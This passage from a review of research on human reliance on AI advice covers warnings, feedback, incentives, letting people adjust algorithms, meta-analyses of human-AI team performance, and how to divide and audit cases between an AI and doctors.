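Warning people about AI errors can make them more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in a medical setting that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. But a general warning does not identify which answers are wrong. The Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

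Practice with feedback could teach people to recognise errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who learned that a chatbot had misled them four times were much better at resisting its next false argument. However, that chatbot had been wrong every time, so the students may just have stopped believing it. Practice would have to mix right and wrong output to teach people to tell them apart.

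Employers could plant known errors in reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 100 and the employer adds four false answers. The reviewer then sees about five times as many errors as before. A reviewer who adjusts to this will become more reluctant to accept answers, but will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewer finds out promptly which ones they missed. The employer would need to count the correct answers reviewers reject as well as the planted errors they catch.

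Incentives can also encourage people to check. In another of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved, and those offered 50 cents over-relied less. Shaw and Nave found that money and feedback together helped people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones on reasoning puzzles. In the flight task, students who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors. In all three cases, people could find the mistake themselves if they tried. A bonus would help less if someone lacked the knowledge to check.

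It is unclear whether any of these effects last. Most of the experiments on explanations, forcing, reliability information and abstention took 10 to 20 minutes per person, which is too short to show whether people who review output every day would stop opening sources or start clicking through a forced delay. The self-rated experts whose AI always gave advice began to ignore it within eight decisions, so reactions can change quickly.

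### Letting people adjust the algorithm

The best-known remedy for under-reliance gives people some control over the output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had 288 people forecast how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Most had to choose between using the model and relying entirely on their own forecasts.

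When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust every forecast changed them by only about five percentiles on average. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model.

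People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. Their adjustments were probably not the reason, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's changes often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. The option to adjust therefore makes people more willing to accept a model's forecasts, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good forecasts from bad ones.

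Whether this helps depends on how accurate the algorithm is compared with the people using it. Suppose people working alone are off by an average of 25 percentiles, and their adjustments raise the model's error from 17.5 to 18.5. If 32% use a model they can't adjust and the rest work alone, the group's average error is 22.6. If 76% use a model they can adjust, it is 20.1. But if the model were off by 30 percentiles, with or without adjustments, the same rise in use would increase the group's error from 26.6 to 28.8. An employer should know that an algorithm is better than its staff before making it more appealing to them.

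The option to adjust may also prevent some of the aversion that follows a visible mistake. In another of the experiments, people who could adjust the model did not lose confidence in it after it made errors, and they were more willing to keep using it. Those who could make only limited adjustments made more accurate forecasts over time than those who could adjust freely.

### Dividing the work

Most of these remedies are designed for a person who sees the AI's answer and then decides. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested how well this arrangement works by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations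 nor displays of the AI's confidence made a measurable difference on average.

Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

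Human-AI combinations also did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose among fixed options. The average effect for creative tasks was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

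In the newer studies, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Studies with explanations also showed larger gains over people working alone. These comparisons are exploratory. Studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the true effect could also have been zero.

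An organisation could instead assign each case entirely to either the AI or a person, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for most chest X-rays. Suppose an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, while a doctor would get 85% right. On the other 300, the AI would get 60% right and the doctor 75%. Working alone on all 1,000 cases, the AI would get 845 right and the doctor 820. If the AI handled the 700 and the doctor the 300, together they would get 890 right, and no one would have to judge whether to accept the AI's advice.

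To divide cases this way, the hospital needs to know how accurate its doctors and the AI are on each group of cases, not just overall. Measuring this would require doctors to judge a sample of cases from each group without seeing the AI's answers, and someone would have to establish the correct answers independently. For decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation would also have to meet one of the regulation's exceptions before leaving cases to the AI.

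The arrangement could also fail without anyone noticing. If the AI's accuracy on its 700 cases fell from 95% to 80%, the total would drop to 785, which is worse than the doctor alone. The hospital could detect such a drop by regularly choosing 100 of those cases at random and establishing the correct answers. It would expect to find about five errors at 95% accuracy and about 20 at 80%. If doctors also judged those 100 cases without the AI, they would keep some practice at the routine work the AI had taken over.
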